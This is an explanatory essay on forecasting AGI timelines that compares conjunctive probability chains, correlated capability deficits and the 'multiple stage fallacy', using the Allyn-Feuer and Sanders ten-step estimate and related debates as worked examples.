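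If the outcome is defined in terms of the ability, the ability is necessary by definition, and the forecast depends only on whether the deficit persists. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* defines AGI in terms of fast learning and puts the chance of reaching it by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. Much of its evidence consists of particular failures. AlphaStar practised StarCraft II for more than 2,500 times as long as a human professional, even on a very generous estimate of the professional's practice. Models couldn't learn from video as they do from text. No language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field when the paper made that claim in November 2025, but the mathematical results of 2026 have since made it false.

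The slow learning is evidence of a broad deficit, but it doesn't justify 99.9% confidence that the deficit will last. According to a footnote in the essay, nobody has any idea when researchers will solve learning from video, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that they won't do it within seven years. Several separate obstacles could justify a probability as low as 0.1% despite this uncertainty. If five independent deficits each had a 25% chance of closing in time, the chance of all five closing would be 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

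### Several deficits and their common causes

Long lists of required abilities make an outcome look unlikely largely because the deficits are assumed to close independently. If an outcome needs five abilities, and each deficit has an 80% chance of closing by T, the chance that all five close by T is 0.8^5, or about 33%, provided that the closures are independent.

Deficits probably don't close independently, because faster research, more computing power and more investment help with nearly all of them at once. Suppose there are five deficits, with a 70% chance that progress is fast and each has a 95% chance of closing, and a 30% chance that progress is slow and each has a 45% chance. Each deficit then has an 80% chance overall, and the chance that all five close is 0.7 × 0.95^5 + 0.3 × 0.45^5, or 55%. If they closed independently, it would be 0.8^5, or 33%.

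The forecaster can reach the same 55% by taking the deficits one at a time and estimating how likely each is to close if the earlier ones have closed.

| Deficit | Chance of closing, given that the earlier ones closed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 87% | 69% |
| Third | 91% | 63% |
| Fourth | 93% | 58% |
| Fifth | 94% | 55% |

The later figures rise because each closure makes the fast world more likely. Conversely, if one deficit is still open at T, the chance of the slow world rises from 30% to 82.5%, and the chance that any other given deficit has closed drops from 80% to 54%.

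Even if a common cause makes the deficits close together, the probability that all of them close can't exceed the probability that the least likely one does, which is 80% here.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates AGI forecasts with Abram Demski, whose forecast divides into two scenarios in much this way. In the shorter one, current models are like the first aeroplanes, crude but based on the right approach. In the longer one, AI can converse fluently without the understanding people once assumed fluency required. Demski gives about a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and expects the yearly chance to fall sharply afterwards, partly because spending on computing can't keep growing at its present pace. A constant hazard rate can't represent this forecast.

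### Workarounds and deficits nobody has named

The formula needs no separate term for workarounds, because a workaround makes the ability unnecessary. P(necessary) should already be the chance that nobody finds another way by T. If a forecaster is 80% sure that no existing method can do without the ability, and thinks there is a 25% chance that someone will find a workaround by T, P(necessary) is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Lowering the persistence figure for the same workaround would count it twice. A later T gives people more time to find workarounds, so it tends to lower P(necessary), just as it tends to lower persistence.

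The effect of doubts about necessity compounds over a list. If each of the five abilities has only a 50% chance of being necessary, each deficit has a 10% chance of blocking the outcome. The chance that none of them blocks it is then 0.9^5, or 59%, even if the deficits are completely independent.

Demski describes a workaround for most of the list. AI would need only the abilities that speed up AI research, and the faster research could then produce the rest. In the two-world example, that would make the fast world more likely. If its chance rose from 70% to 85%, the chance of closing all five deficits would rise from 55% to 66%.

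Tsvi doubts that the necessary research would go even twice as fast. On this view, the missing ideas are the kind most scientists never have, so giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many ideas. Laboratories also wouldn't gain anything by working faster on something else. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against this view, but weaker evidence for ideas that are slow to test.

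An attendee at a live discussion between Tsvi and Demski raised another difficulty. An optimist can suggest a plausible fix for every shortcoming a sceptic names, but should still expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. A forecaster can treat these as extra items on the list. In the two-world example, adding a sixth deficit like the others lowers the chance of success from 55% to 52%. Treating the sixth as independent would give 44%, which is too low because closing the first five makes the fast world almost certain.

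That 52% may still be too high. An unnamed deficit may be discovered only after the named ones are fixed, leaving researchers little time to work on it. Demski replies that AI developers can keep trying, since a failed attempt to build a more capable system rarely prevents them from making another. This is a good reason to expect them to fix everything on the list eventually, but it doesn't show that they will do so by T.

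### Delay and blockage

A deficit that blocks AGI through 2030 may delay it only until 2032. The deficit with a 60% chance of being necessary to fix and a 50% chance of staying open until the end of 2030 has a 30% chance of blocking AGI until then. If it closes at the historical rate of about 11% a year after that, the chance that it is still open at the end of 2035 is 29%, and the chance of a block falls to 17%. A sceptic who wants to rule out AGI for a generation needs evidence about how long the deficit will stay open after 2030.

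Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of a block by assuming that the outcome follows as soon as the deficit closes. If companies would need two years to turn on-the-job learning into AGI, the deficit has to close by the end of 2028 for AGI to arrive by the end of 2030. At the constant rate that gives an even chance of closure within four years, the chance of closure within two years is 29%. The chance of a block by the end of 2030 is then 0.6 × 0.71, or 42%.

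### An estimate with ten steps

The best-known long chain of this kind is Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. Under the contest's demanding definition, AGI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take to mean under $25 an hour. They estimate the chance of each step by 2043, given success in the steps before it.

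| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the project | 70% |
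| Delay caused by AI doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The estimates multiply to 0.4%. The two software steps have a combined chance of 24%, and the chance that none of the five possible disasters derails progress is 38%, but the three steps on running costs, robots and production have a combined chance of only 4.4%. Even if both software steps were certain to succeed, the total would be only 1.7%. Anyone who quotes the "<1%" as evidence that AI lacks some mental ability is therefore misreading it. Sanders said they would have given higher odds to a looser definition, such as AI as smart as a human.

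Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and a total of 50% requires an average of about 93% per step. They defend the method against two objections.

One objection is that they ignored parallel routes. They reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. They firmly assume only that AGI will run on electrically powered semiconductor chips from expensive factories, which is hard to dispute for a date as early as 2043.

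The other objection is that the probabilities aren't truly conditional. They answer that a world on course for AGI would build power plants and chip factories far faster than today's world does, and would already have much cheaper chips. They assume such a world would also face more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though less from natural ones. So they raised the probabilities of some steps and lowered others.

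### The multiple stage fallacy

An objection to such chains is older than the paper. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes three ways in which they give answers that are too low:

- People use the ordinary probability of a late stage instead of its probability in a world where every earlier stage has succeeded. Even those who try to condition properly rarely adjust enough for how surprising that world would be.
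- They overlook other routes, so that some of the listed stages aren't required.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance in each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance. Two more stages at 50% each would imply 25%. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* adds that the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place because Trump had won enough delegates in the fifth.

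The case is consistent with a low original forecast. Suppose a forecaster had given Trump a 5% chance of being a strong candidate, and had put his chance of passing each stage at 95% if he was strong and 45% if he wasn't. His chance of passing any single stage, viewed alone, would be 47.5%, close to Silver's figure. His chance of passing all six would be 4.5%, compared with 1.1% if the stages were independent. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two would be 56%. A low starting estimate is therefore compatible with a high later one, but multiplying six moderate probabilities can't produce both.

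Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method goes too far. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Yudkowsky had called ridiculous. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and could see no other route with a realistic chance. He also had no motive to lower the estimate by listing extra stages, since he wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold in advance for signing up. He accepts that fully imagining a surprising world is hard, and that predictions made this way therefore deserve less trust.

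Kaufman also points out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and that it works much better than a single guess. This example supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports guessing them. A company's figures are already conditional because it can measure what share of the people who reached one step went on to the next, whereas nobody can measure how often a civilisation that has invented AGI algorithms goes on to build cheap robots. Still, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. Other commenters complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

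The same dispute arises over estimates of danger. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. The blogger claimed that each probability was conditional on the earlier stages, and noted that people also err by failing to multiply at all. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms replies that calling a figure conditional doesn't make it so. Harms imagines a forecaster who divides a century into years and gives humanity a vague 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. Multiplying those figures implies a 63% chance of extinction, though the forecaster had no opinion about any particular year. Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages omit, such as deliberate misuse, which the blogger had estimated separately at 8%.

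The objection about middling probabilities has some force against the ten-step estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 2.3% chance that the first four steps all succeed. A world where they did would have far exceeded the pair's expectations, and would probably have remarkable AI to help with construction. Yet even then they give the fifth step, the growth in chips and power, only a 46% chance. They could reply that an AGI can't help build the factories needed to train it. That is true of the first AGI, but the weaker AI that came before it could help.

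The steps can also substitute for one another. If running an AGI takes very little computing power, the world needs fewer new chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allow for this by averaging over a wide range of computing requirements.

One critic objected that wars and similar events are delays, and that factors which speed up or slow down a project should be added together, so that good luck in one can offset bad luck in another. Five independent factors that are equally likely to help or hurt will all help only 3% of the time, but their total effect may well be positive half the time. Sanders answered that the figures for disasters give only the chance of a delay beyond 2043. That is the right probability to use, but it depends heavily on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If the arrival date were equally likely to fall anywhere in the ten years before the deadline, a two-year delay would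 cause a miss only one time in five. Sanders expects little time to spare because the earlier steps are so hard, so a reader who is more optimistic about those steps should also think disasters are less likely to cause a miss.

### Which of the ten steps later events bear on

Nobody can score the estimate before 2043, but some evidence has changed since 2023. Reasoning models and the new mathematics of 2026 should raise the 60% for algorithms, though not to certainty, because the standard covers nearly all valuable work.

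The evidence on fast learning is mixed. This step concerns how long an AI takes to learn, not how many examples it needs, so thousands of copies learning in parallel would count. Sanders expected the bottleneck to be feedback from the real world, and pointed out that self-driving car companies were spending billions on fleets and human supervision despite having simulators. The slow spread of driverless taxis since then supports his view. But language models have become very good at work that a computer can check.

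Running costs have probably changed the most. The cost of attempting an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell by more than 99% within about a year. Although a puzzle isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, that fall is hard to reconcile with a low probability of cheaper AI over twenty years. The 16% also relies on a high estimate of how much computing the brain does. Sanders conceded that dividing that estimate by ten or a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step, which by itself would raise the total to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

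There has been no comparable change in robotics, since no machine can yet do general housework or car maintenance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected fast progress to make regulation more likely, so progress in algorithms may reduce the chance of avoiding it.

If a forecaster now gives 85% to algorithms, 50% to fast learning and 40% to running costs, and leaves the other seven steps unchanged, the total rises to 1.8%. If the same progress also makes robots 80% likely and the growth in chips and power 70% likely, the total reaches 3.6%. These are large proportional increases, but AGI under this very strict definition remains unlikely. It is more productive to debate the definition, because an outcome such as automated AI research may need neither robots nor a price of $25 an hour, and without those requirements most of the steps no longer apply.

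### Optimistic chains

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are often conjunctions as well, although people rarely write out the steps. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research is sceptical of a forecast that Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined the term by a list of properties, beginning with intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Each added property can only lower the probability that the forecast comes true. An impressive result in mathematics satisfies part of one property, and a reader who takes it as confirmation of the whole forecast is making the optimist's error about narrow fixes.

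If AI employees need several abilities, the chance of having them by a given date can't be higher than the chance of the least likely ability arriving by then. Suppose someone thinks an AI employee must be able to improve at a job and must also have four other abilities. They give the first a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and each of the others an 85% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them arrive in time is 26%. A common cause could raise that figure, but not above 50%. If the same person gives AI employees a 70% chance by that date, either at least one of the numbers is wrong or improving at a job isn't necessary.

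The answer is below 50%, and how far below depends on whether the remaining problems are separate. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and the nature of the gap between clean and messy work is one of the biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure that gap with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

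If one weakness causes the manager's trouble with staff, suppliers and paperwork, and it has a 60% chance of being fixed by some date, the manager has about a 60% chance of becoming competent by then. If the trouble comes from three independent weaknesses, each with a 60% chance of being fixed, the figure is 22%. Testing several generations of models in the same café would help to tell these cases apart, since performance in all three areas should improve together if there is only one weakness.
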